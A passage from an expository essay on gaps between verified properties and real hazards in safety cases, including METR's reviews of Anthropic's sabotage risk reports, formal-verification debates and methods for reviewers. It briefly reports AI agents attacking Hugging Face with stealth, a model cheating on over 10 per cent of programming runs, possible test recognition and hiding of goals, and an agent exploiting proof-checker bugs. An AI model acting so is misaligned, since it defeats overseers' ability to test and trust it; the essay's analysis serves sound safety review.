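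The team had not yet chosen the required share, and nobody has gathered the evidence. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that RobotCorp could safely deploy the agent. They changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to keep paying for the controls and tests that might later justify deployment.

They would welcome a true inability case that customers could use anywhere, but expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. As evidence, they cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

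### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, which evaluates AI models, has had much better access to a developer than DeepMind's reviewers did. It has published reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of automating research and on sabotage, meaning actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material and answered its questions. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the 2026 reviews but did not use it.

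| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | Does METR agree? | METR's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Yes | Sufficient overall |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Yes | Several supporting claims are weak |
| Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | Yes | Inadequate |

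Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic organised its sabotage reports around eight or nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and argued that each contributed little risk. This avoids relying on one condition for every kind of harm, but each argument still needs relevant evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) questions, among other things, whether the limits Anthropic claimed for Opus 4 were relevant to the hazard. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal or recognising a test might be simple, so a limit on complex tasks would not rule out either. METR also said Anthropic had not explained how it knew that some forms of sabotage, such as tampering with training data, were too complex for the model. METR still considered the risk low, partly because Opus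 4's capabilities were so limited.

The review also led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real reasons out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

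By the time of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the model, Opus 4.6, was more capable, but the evidence had not improved enough to match. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of its abilities was a survey of 16 employees. METR was unsure about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might have recognised them as tests. METR had also found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

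METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This public use is useful evidence about what the model can do, but weaker evidence about sabotage, which could stay hidden for months before it contributed to a catastrophe.

The mismatch was greatest in the report on automated research. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the result would have been consistent with a 49 per cent chance, which is not very low. Five initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them. METR (2026) published two versions of its review and recommends the original, which also criticises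 Anthropic for reporting that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR accepted that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Its conclusion does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic assessed separately in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

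A more precise survey would not have solved another problem. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objects that Anthropic treated the model's inability to fully automate AI research as enough to keep the risk low. But a model could do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Such a model could not fully automate research, but it might still speed up AI progress enough to create the dangers Anthropic had in mind.

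## What the seven cases share and where they differ

METR's objection to Anthropic's report on automated research and the main objection to DeepMind's safety case both concern a danger that does not require the ability the developer had ruled out. All seven cases lack a step between the verified property and the hazard, but the missing step varies.

| Case | Verified property | Hazard | Missing step | Did the authors state the limit? | Did harm follow? |
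|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi handshake | The session key stays secret | Outsiders read the traffic | No packet number repeats under one key | Partly: the cipher's proof named this condition | Researchers demonstrated attacks |
| ACAS Xu networks | Facts about single advisories | Near mid-air collision | A series of advisories keeps the aircraft apart | Yes | Only in simulation |
| Robustness certificates | Small changes to an image do not alter its label | An attacker makes a car misread a sign | Attackers make only small changes, and these never alter what people see | Yes, for the size of the change | Only in experiments |
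| Driving rules (RSS) | A car that obeys the rules is never responsible for a collision | Injury | Other people obey the rules, and brakes and roads are as assumed | Yes | Only in worked examples |
| libcrux | Some modules match their specifications | Messages or keys leak | The specifications and the surrounding code are correct | In technical posts, but not in marketing | Decryption failures in Signal, according to Kobeissi |
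| Guaranteed safe AI | A system meets its specification in a world model | Harm to people | The model matches the world | Yes | No, and few such systems exist |
| DeepMind's safety case | Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tests of two abilities | Severe harm | Severe harm requires both abilities | Yes, as a list of doubts | None reported |

Researchers found most of these gaps by looking for them rather than by investigating accidents, so the table does not show how often such gaps hurt people.

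### Kinds of gap

The Wi-Fi standard's list of properties was too short. Anyone who reads the ACAS Xu results as proof against collisions mistakes one component, a single decision, for the whole system. Robustness certificates use the wrong measure of change, since distance between pixel values poorly reflects what people see. RSS defines safety by responsibility rather than harm. In cryptographic software, the proofs omitted some code or checked code against a weak specification. The danger in guaranteed safe AI is mistaking a model for the world, and DeepMind's safety case relies on a condition whose necessity is doubtful.

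Some cases fit more than one of these descriptions. The Wi-Fi case also involved mistaking components for the whole system, because the handshake and the cipher had separate proofs. A self-driving car that uses dry-road braking values in the rain has a model that does not match the world, regardless of who is responsible for a crash.

A more useful distinction between the kinds of gap is what it would take to close them. More proof can close the gap for Wi-Fi, ACAS Xu and libcrux. Cremers and colleagues proved that packet numbers never repeat in the repaired Wi-Fi protocol. Teuber and colleagues used a proof about collisions to derive what a network must do. Google DeepMind has extended proofs to Signal's unmodified code. In all three cases, the missing step concerned software or simple motion, so researchers could state it formally and prove it.

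In the other four cases, the missing step is about what people see in a picture, how they behave on a road, how the world responds to an AI system, or what a model would need in order to do severe harm. Engineers can gather evidence about these things, but the result will usually be an estimate.

The same proof can be on either side of this line, depending on the hazard. Moon and Varshney's proof nearly closes the gap for file access, but extending it to deception would require a formal definition of deception.

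### Four conditions for a proof of safety

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) treats "no exploit exists" as a statement about every possible input, which logicians call Π1. One working exploit refutes the statement, but no finite number of passed tests can establish it. A proof can, usually by using an invariant, which is a property that holds when the program starts, remains true after every step, and rules out a violation. By induction, the program is then safe on every input, however long it runs.

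Even so, Kang and Kim say, such a proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe only under four conditions, none of which the proof establishes:

1. The verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs.
2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent.
3. The definitions are adequate, so that "safe" in the proof means what people mean by it.
4. The model fits the deployed system.

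The verifier is itself a program, so its soundness is another claim about every possible input. Two 2026 releases of the proof language Lean fixed a total of four soundness bugs. An OpenAI agent had used one of these bugs to produce two separate proofs of a contradiction. Rushby's 2010 remark that nobody had exploited such a bug to prove a false theorem is therefore out of date.

Consistency matters because if a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves that a program never violates its specification, then the program never does. If it did, some input would cause a violation after a finite number of steps. The theory could prove that too, since it can prove the result of any finite computation, and it would then contradict itself. However, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Kang and Kim consider it worthwhile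 to assume consistency, because every proof in the theory relies on that same assumption and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

People have to judge whether the definitions are adequate by reading the formal statement and comparing it with what they wanted. The fit between model and system depends on what Kang and Kim call the schema, which fixes what each symbol in the model stands for in the world. The schema is only a definition within the proof, so no deduction can reveal that it is wrong. Their example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an environment that had passed its tests. The deployed environment could do things that the tested model of it could not. The fit can also change after the proof is finished. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of an outside service that changes the format of its replies.

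None of the seven relevance gaps comes from an unsound verifier or an inconsistent theory. One libcrux fault did involve a contradiction, but it put the proofs themselves in doubt, so it isn't a relevance gap. Inadequate definitions explain the short list of Wi-Fi properties, the use of blame in place of injury, and the certificates for redrawn digits. They also explain the ACAS Xu gap if someone uses the ten properties as a definition of safe flight. A poor fit between model and system explains the wet road, the inaccurate world models, and the faults in libcrux's unverified code, where the whole library could do things that the verified modules could not.

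DeepMind's safety case fits none of the four conditions. It contains no proof, and its doubtful premise is an empirical claim about what severe harm requires. The libcrux modules whose proofs the build skipped don't fit either, because the conditions apply only when someone has run the verifier.

Kang and Kim add that everything except the schema can be shared across proofs. This is true of a verifier or a theory, but much less so of definitions. A standard's list of Wi-Fi properties, for example, doesn't help with a driving rule. In these cases, the definitions caused as much trouble as the models.

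### The argument that proof cannot close the gap

The point about models is older than any of the seven cases. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

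Smith argues that a proof of correctness shows only that two descriptions agree, the program and its specification, and that the specification can be wrong too. Suppose a program has to split a number C into two factors, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7, and the proof will still be valid. If the programmer then forbids the number 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

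The other reason is that both descriptions rely on a model of the world. Every model must leave things out, but a machine acts on the world, including whatever the model left out. Smith says there is no theory of how well models fit the world. Simulations do not solve this because they use a model too.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, which people can know about only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

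Smith's argument applies to the seven cases better than Fetzer's, because none of the gaps arose from a computer failing to carry out its program. The ACAS Xu networks gave exactly the advice their weights determined, and that advice led to a near collision.

### The replies from formal methods

Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) protested in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. They called his target a "straw man" because people in the field had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer replied that he had not called verification useless, but had argued that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

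His target was at least partly real. McCarthy (1989), in a draft reply to him titled *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, gives the field's goal as "to eliminate testing the program on cases". But McCarthy also lists five ways a verified program can still fail, including a faulty machine and a specification that does not describe what the customer wanted.

Barwise argued in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that if Fetzer's argument ruled out program verification, it would also rule out the rest of applied mathematics. Engineers constantly prove things about models and then rely on those models being close enough to reality. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most models of other things. He was more worried about models of a computer's surroundings, which may have to include what users believe and want. He thought many supposed program errors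 were failures to anticipate how people would use the program.

McCarthy makes a similar distinction with a program that helps control landings at an airport. One kind of specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For instance, it might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Another kind requires that the aircraft land safely. Getting from the first to the second takes a theory of how sensors, radios, aircraft and pilots behave. This is the satisfaction argument again, with the theory in place of W.

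Ladkin (2019) gives a very short refutation of Fetzer in a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*. If a specification is equivalent to "true", any program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This shows that some verification of real programs is possible, although the property verified is the least useful one possible.

The more practical reply is that a proof narrows down where a failure can be. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer). In 2009 the project's Gerwin Klein explained that the proof took 7,500 lines of code "out of the equation" (recounted in Murray and van Oorschot 2018, *BP*). Attackers and reviewers then have to concentrate on the assumptions and the unverified parts.

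A later seL4 proof shows that the remaining doubts can be justified. In 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, researchers proved that the kernel keeps separate programs from passing information to each other. They warned that the proof did not exclude leaks through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, a researcher found such a leak on the same type of processor for which they had verified the kernel. The team then began a proof that would cover every such part listed in a detailed model of the processor.

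Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who want to abandon testing completely. The seL4 developers still test unverified configurations, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what users expect. Paulson says that, on the evidence, people do not find bugs in verified code. Most of the bugs reported by users of the HACL* library were in its unverified 1 per cent, which supports his claim.

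This reply is convincing about where bugs in code are likely to be, but a count of verified lines can exaggerate how much safer the system is. For example, most of the danger from a DNA synthesiser comes from which orders people sign, not from the software that checks the signatures.

### Who dropped the qualification

Stating the limits of a verified property helps only people who read them. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot searched Google and found over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. The main theorem is also hard to read. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand it well enough to lecture on it.

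In the 1980s, the marketers of Viper, a microprocessor for uses such as nuclear power stations, left out the limits of its proofs. Avra Cohn, who did the proofs, describes what they covered in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989). Cohn had finished a proof for an abstract version of the design, but that proof did not examine how the chip does arithmetic. The proof for a more detailed version was incomplete, and neither proof covered what happens when an operator resets the chip. The marketers nevertheless claimed in promotional material that "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform" to the specification. Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level.

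The libcrux dispute partly fits this pattern because Cryspen's advertising was broader than its chief research scientist's description. But the library's status document was also wrong, and it could mislead even a specialist who ignored the advertising.

In the Wi-Fi case, the specialists gave a narrow theorem a broad title. But the standard had a deeper fault, because even a reader who understood the theorem perfectly and checked it against the standard's list of properties would have found nothing wrong.

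Robustness researchers mostly misled each other by treating a toy problem as a model of real attackers. The original RSS paper stated its assumptions, but an enthusiast left some of them out of a forum post until a reader objected. IEEE kept the qualification in its related standard.

*Reluplex* left the question of collisions to later work, and its networks were a research benchmark, so no pilot depended on a misreading of the results. Dalrymple and colleagues state that every certificate in guaranteed safe AI is relative to a model, but a phrase like "provably safe DNA synthesis" omits that qualification. DeepMind published its doubts in detail but still stated a broad conclusion, and it is unclear whether this misled anyone.

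Critics can drop qualifications too. In the debate over Fetzer, Barwise quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare as saying that deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point out that Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words did not settle the matter, since "environment" could mean a computer's real surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

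A qualification is less likely to get lost if it appears next to the claim it limits. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a widely used library in 11.4 hours for $467, and notes in the same paragraph that the proofs cover functional correctness but not attacks that exploit running time or other side effects of the computation. This works only for limits that the authors know about, so it would not have helped with the Wi-Fi standard, whose authors did not know that their list was too short.

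## How reviewers find irrelevant claims in a safety argument

Reviewers of a safety case have to look for gaps that its writers missed. Checking the proof more carefully will not reveal these gaps, so starting from the hazard and working towards the proof is more useful.

### Six steps from the hazard to the proof

Reviewers can do this in six steps, which combine several established methods:

1. Write the hazard down before reading the proof, in words that do not refer to the system's design.
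2. List the paths that could lead to the hazard. Use accident records, experience with similar systems, and people who did not help to build this one.
3. State the verified property in plain words. Make clear whether it concerns a single output, a component, a model or the installed system.
4. Mark the paths that the property blocks.
5. Suppose that the property always holds, and describe in detail how the harm could still occur.
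6. For each step from the property to the hazard, name the assumption it needs and find out who has checked it.

The first two steps come early because a reviewer who has just read a proof about overdoses will probably think mostly about overdoses. The fifth step keeps the discussion from returning to whether the proof is correct. For WPA2, a reviewer would have asked how an outsider could read the traffic without learning the key. A cryptographer might well have answered that a keystream could repeat, although this is easy to say in hindsight.

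### A pharmacy system that never exceeds the maximum dose

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to write medication orders from doctors' notes. The developer has proved that no order exceeds the drug's maximum dose, and presents this proof as the main evidence that the system is safe. The hospital has records of 200 medication incidents from the past five years.

The reviewer first writes down the hazard: a patient receives a harmful medicine or dose, or does not receive one they need. The reviewer then sorts the incidents by cause before reading what the developer has proved.

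| Cause of the incident | Incidents | Does the property block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above the maximum for the drug | 30 | Yes, under some assumptions |
| Dose below the maximum but too high for this patient | 45 | No |
| Wrong drug or wrong patient | 40 | No |
| Allergy or harmful combination of drugs | 35 | No |
| Dose missing, late or too low | 30 | No |
| Correct order, but staff prepared or gave the medicine wrongly | 20 | No |

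The proof can remove at most 30 of the 200 incidents, or 15 per cent.

In the fifth step, the reviewer assumes that the property holds and describes a patient who is harmed anyway. An 82-year-old with failing kidneys needs a blood thinner that the kidneys clear from the body. Every order the system places is within the limit, at 80 per cent of the maximum dose, which is normal for a healthy adult. Over several days the drug builds up in the patient's blood and causes internal bleeding.

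The sixth step concerns the 30 incidents that the property might block. To prevent all of them, the hospital needs several assumptions:

- The table of maximum doses is correct.
- The system looks up the right drug and does not confuse milligrams with micrograms.
- The limit covers everything the patient takes in a day, not just each order.
- Every order goes through the system.
- Staff give the dose in the order.

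The third assumption may well be false. Many products contain paracetamol, and the usual maximum for an adult is 4 grams a day. Two orders for different products could each provide 3 grams a day, which is within the limit, but together they would give the patient 6 grams. If 6 of the 30 overdoses happened this way, a proof about single orders could prevent only 24 incidents, or 12 per cent.

A reviewer who counts incidents can also undervalue a proof. If the 30 overdoses caused 6 of the hospital's 10 deaths from medication, the verified property could prevent up to 60 per cent of those deaths. The reviewer should therefore repeat the calculation for the most serious harm.

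People wrote all the orders in the hospital's records, so the records may not show the kinds of mistake an AI system would make. An AI system could misread one abbreviation and repeat the mistake for hundreds of patients in a night. The dose limit could itself do harm, since a patient who has taken morphine for months may need far more than the usual maximum. So although the proof could prevent up to 15 per cent of incidents like those in the records, the total number of incidents could still rise.

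### Fallacies in three industrial safety cases

The developer uses a fact about one cause of harm to support a claim about all of them. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for mistakes of this sort in real safety cases. From eight published arguments, they chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately and then agreed on a list of fallacies. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

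The first case argued that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. The second argued for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation and claimed that the formation would stay stable enough for ten million years. The third was a preliminary argument for managing all European airspace under one organisation.

| Fallacy | Vertical separation | Waste storage | Whole airspace |
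|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Generalising from too few examples | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Assuming the whole is like its parts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Omitting key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 |

The first three rows are fallacies of relevance, in which a premise has no bearing on the claim it is supposed to support. They make up 24 of the 45 fallacies, but 15 of the 16 entries under "using the wrong reasons" are the same inference repeated. Counting that inference once leaves 10 fallacies of relevance out of 31.

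In one example, the claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of the four supporting premises were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training programme, and all three could be true of a badly designed programme. Only the fourth premise was relevant to validity.

The whole-airspace case contained the same mistake that misled people about WPA2. Its argument was that the airspace would be safe because each region would be, but it left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

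Greenwell and colleagues used these findings and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers of safety cases. They first tried to sort the fallacies by whether they concerned relevance, acceptability or sufficiency, but this did not help reviewers, who would have had to know what was wrong with an argument before they could look it up. They settled on eight groups, most of them based on kinds of argument. A reviewer who comes across statistics, for example, can check for small samples, unrepresentative samples and false precision. Another entry, "oversimplification", covers evidence from a model that nobody has shown to match the real system. Such models are the main worry about guaranteed safe AI.

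Three safety cases, chosen because they were easy to follow, cannot show how common such fallacies are. Two were also preliminary, so their authors might have corrected some mistakes later.

### What checking the logic can find

Some researchers want to write safety arguments in formal logic so that a program can check them. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon examined which mistakes this would remove.

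A formal fallacy is a fault in an argument's form, so it can be found even when meaningless symbols replace all the terms. For example, "if the sensor has failed, the light is on; the light is on; therefore the sensor has failed" is wrong whatever the sensor and the light are. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. Graydon's example has three premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and whatever is true of banks in this respect is true of each particular bank. A logic program derives the conclusion that the Desert Bank is next to a river because it cannot detect that "bank" means a business in one premise and the side of a river in another.

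None of the seven kinds of fallacy in the three industrial cases is strictly formal, so it is unclear whether a proof checker would have helped with any of them. An engineer can also write a fallacy of relevance as a formal rule. Graydon's example is the rule that a program meets its deadlines if somebody has reviewed its code and it has passed its unit tests. A checker will accept this rule and derive the conclusion, although neither condition shows that the program is fast enough. It would also accept a rule that an order within the maximum dose is safe.

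Rushby hoped that automatic checking would leave human reviewers more time for the premises. Graydon objects that people cannot judge a premise without seeing how the argument uses it. For example, an engineer may have correctly measured how long a task takes when nothing interrupts it, but that measurement is misleading in an argument about a computer that does interrupt the task.

Graydon reviewed twenty papers that proposed some kind of formal safety argument. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Only Rushby acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis that still needed testing. Many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors cannot read formal logic, and if they misunderstand the argument, formalising it could cause more mistakes than it prevents.

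Formalising an argument can help reviewers find relevance gaps because it can force the authors to write down the rule that connects their evidence to their claim. People still have to decide whether the rule is true, but they are more likely to question it if they can see it.

### Side-claims, counter-cases and the weight of evidence

The review method Assurance 2.0 calls for this rule even in arguments written in ordinary language. The rule is written as a side-claim, which states why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the larger claim. The pharmacy developer would have to write something like "an order can harm a patient only if it exceeds the maximum dose". A pharmacist would reject that sentence, but might read through a long proof without noticing that the proof relied on it.

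A counter-case is a full argument, with its own evidence, that a claim is false. A reviewer might argue that the system will harm patients with kidney disease, and cite past incidents in which the dose was too high for the patient. The developer then has to answer this, for example by showing that the system adjusts doses for kidney function. DeepMind's external reviewers took a similar approach when they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

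Arguing the opposite side can help reviewers counter confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns that safety cases encourage this bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson wants engineers to look for ways the system could be dangerous. A reviewer who reads only the developer's safety case is open to the same bias, because the developer chose which evidence to include.

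Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation measures, like the grades that DeepMind's reviewers gave to test results. One of the simplest is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here are some invented figures for the pharmacy, starting from 50 per cent confidence in each claim:

| Evidence | Claim | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | New confidence |
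|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose proof succeeds | No order exceeds the maximum | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 99.9% |
| The dose proof succeeds | The system causes fewer incidents than current practice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| The system does well in a trial on old prescriptions | The system causes fewer incidents than current practice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |

At 50 per cent confidence, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.125 gives odds of 1.125 to 1, which is a confidence of 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53 per cent.

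The dose proof is almost conclusive about the first claim but nearly useless for the second, because a developer whose system handles allergies, kidney disease and drug combinations badly could complete it about as easily as one whose system handles them well. The trial is much less rigorous than a proof, but it supports the second claim better because a dangerous system would probably do badly in it.

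Reviewers would have to guess most of these probabilities. The comparison is still useful when the guesses are rough, because changing 0.8 to 0.7 would raise the second result to only 56 per cent. Reviewers also should not multiply the ratios of overlapping tests, because that counts the same evidence several times.

### Removing reasons for doubt

A relevance gap is a defeater for the step from the evidence to the claim, even if the claim happens to be true.

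*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) describes eliminative argumentation, a way of building a safety case by removing defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. The people building the case state a claim, list its defeaters, and deal with each one by adding evidence or changing the claim. Their confidence grows as they remove more doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a drone. The claim is that its battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated."

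The method cannot remove doubts that nobody has thought of. The pharmacy developer could deal with twenty doubts about the maximum-dose table and never consider kidney disease, so the number of doubts removed is a poor measure of safety. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a later warning by Graydon that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis, which looks for hazards directly.

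Checklists can help reviewers look for more kinds of flaws. Gohar and colleagues collected defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers and sorted them into seven categories. One category is logical fallacies, including fallacies of relevance, such as arguing that a drone is safe because it has a high-resolution camera for navigation. Another covers changes in the surroundings, such as strong wind that drains the battery faster than planned. A third covers faulty evidence, such as a wind forecast from a machine-learning model trained on data that omitted the effects of tall buildings.

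They quote Rushby's view that a systematic search for defeaters may help "counteract the influence of confirmation bias". This is plausible, because a checklist makes people consider doubts they would prefer to ignore. But a list drawn from six arguments will miss dangers that none of their authors or critics noticed.

A team may also find a good defeater and then lose track of why it mattered. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. They based the form on a review of 46 papers, and they found that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate.

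The main example concerns a disputed claim that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. The safety argument depended on the assumption that combining radar, cameras and radio signals makes detection more reliable, since one sensor can make up for another. But when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors. The drone then switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions.

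The team's response on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This would reduce glare but not correct a badly calibrated sensor or remove radar clutter, which the card also lists as causes. A reviewer should therefore apply the same six steps to the response, asking which causes it blocks and how the drone could still miss an aircraft. The card does list the remaining risks and mark the defeater as open.

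Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that a team could misuse the cards through "defeater hacking", which means recording many minor doubts and leaving out the serious ones so that the safety case looks well tested. Reviewers can partly guard against this by comparing the cards with an independent list of paths to the hazard and seeing which paths have no card.

### How well human reviewers do

Most of the evidence on human reviewers shows how much they agree, not whether they are right. In the vertical-separation case, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other found 18, but they had only 4 in common. Much of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated inference after the first few times. Even so, each found two ambiguous phrases, with no overlap. The reviewer with more experience in logic found more kinds of fallacy.

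Two safety experts also often disagreed when they rated 171 defeaters generated by a language model. The defeaters were for two industrial safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Each expert scored three parts of every defeater: what the flaw was, where in the safety case it occurred, and why it mattered. A score of 0 meant absent or unusable, 1 meant generic, and 2 meant specific and reasonable.

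Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for why the flaw mattered in the cruise-control case, which is the part closest to a judgement of relevance. The experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Because both of them gave a 2 to most defeaters, chance alone would have produced agreement on 57 per cent, so

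kappa = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The experts could have disagreed without being careless, since they may have had different knowledge of the systems or different ideas of what counted as specific. But a safety case that passes one expert's review could fail another's, so a single reviewer is a weak safeguard.

Controlled trials would provide better evidence. Researchers could plant known relevance gaps in safety cases, randomly assign reviewers to work with or without a method, and count the gaps and false alarms each group reports. Greenwell and colleagues planned similar trials with students and professional engineers to test whether their list of fallacies made reviewers more accurate, but their paper contains no results. Graydon later proposed experiments to measure how many formal fallacies people miss, how long reviews take, and how well different readers understand a formal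 argument. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies of their cards to future work.

So none of these papers shows that its method helps reviewers find more relevance gaps. The support for the methods consists of examples and the reasonable idea that people find more problems when they have to look for them. The six-step procedure has no better support.

### AI models as reviewers

A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may mostly check how the argument is presented. An AI model could read all of the text quickly, so several groups have tested whether models can help review safety cases.

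Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models worked through the four steps in a widely used standard for drawing safety arguments as diagrams:

1. Find the claims and trace each one to its evidence.
2. Look for structural errors, such as circular arguments and claims without support.
3. Check that the wording is complete and clear.
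4. Challenge the argument and look for defeaters.

Reviewers consider relevance mainly in the last step, which the standard treats as the hardest. A reviewer who stops after the third step could approve the pharmacy argument, since its claim is clear and has a proof.

Yu and colleagues scored the models' reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, ahead of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. The scores do not directly measure what share of the real faults a model found, and a well-written review can miss the most important one. All four models are also far behind those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

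Rohlinger and colleagues automated a different task, judging the quality of the 171 generated defeaters. They trained a program on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike. It reproduced the scores fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.84 (1 is perfect). This makes the scoring more consistent, but the program learned from the cases that were easiest to agree on, along with any mistakes the two experts shared.

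The researchers' automatic measure of relevance is a doubtful guide to relevance gaps. It converts the defeater and the parts of the safety case into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how similar they are. A doubt about the maximum-dose table would score high against a safety case about maximum doses. A doubt about kidney disease might score lower because the developer never mentioned kidneys, even though that omission is why the doubt matters. The researchers also measure novelty, which could partly make up for this.

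More recent models did poorly at a related task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was preferred by experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another researcher would agree on an estimated 77 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. When two proposals addressed the same question, models also seemed to pay too much attention to how well each one answered it. A reviewer with this habit might approve a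 proof because it answers the developer's question well, without checking whether the question covers the hazard.

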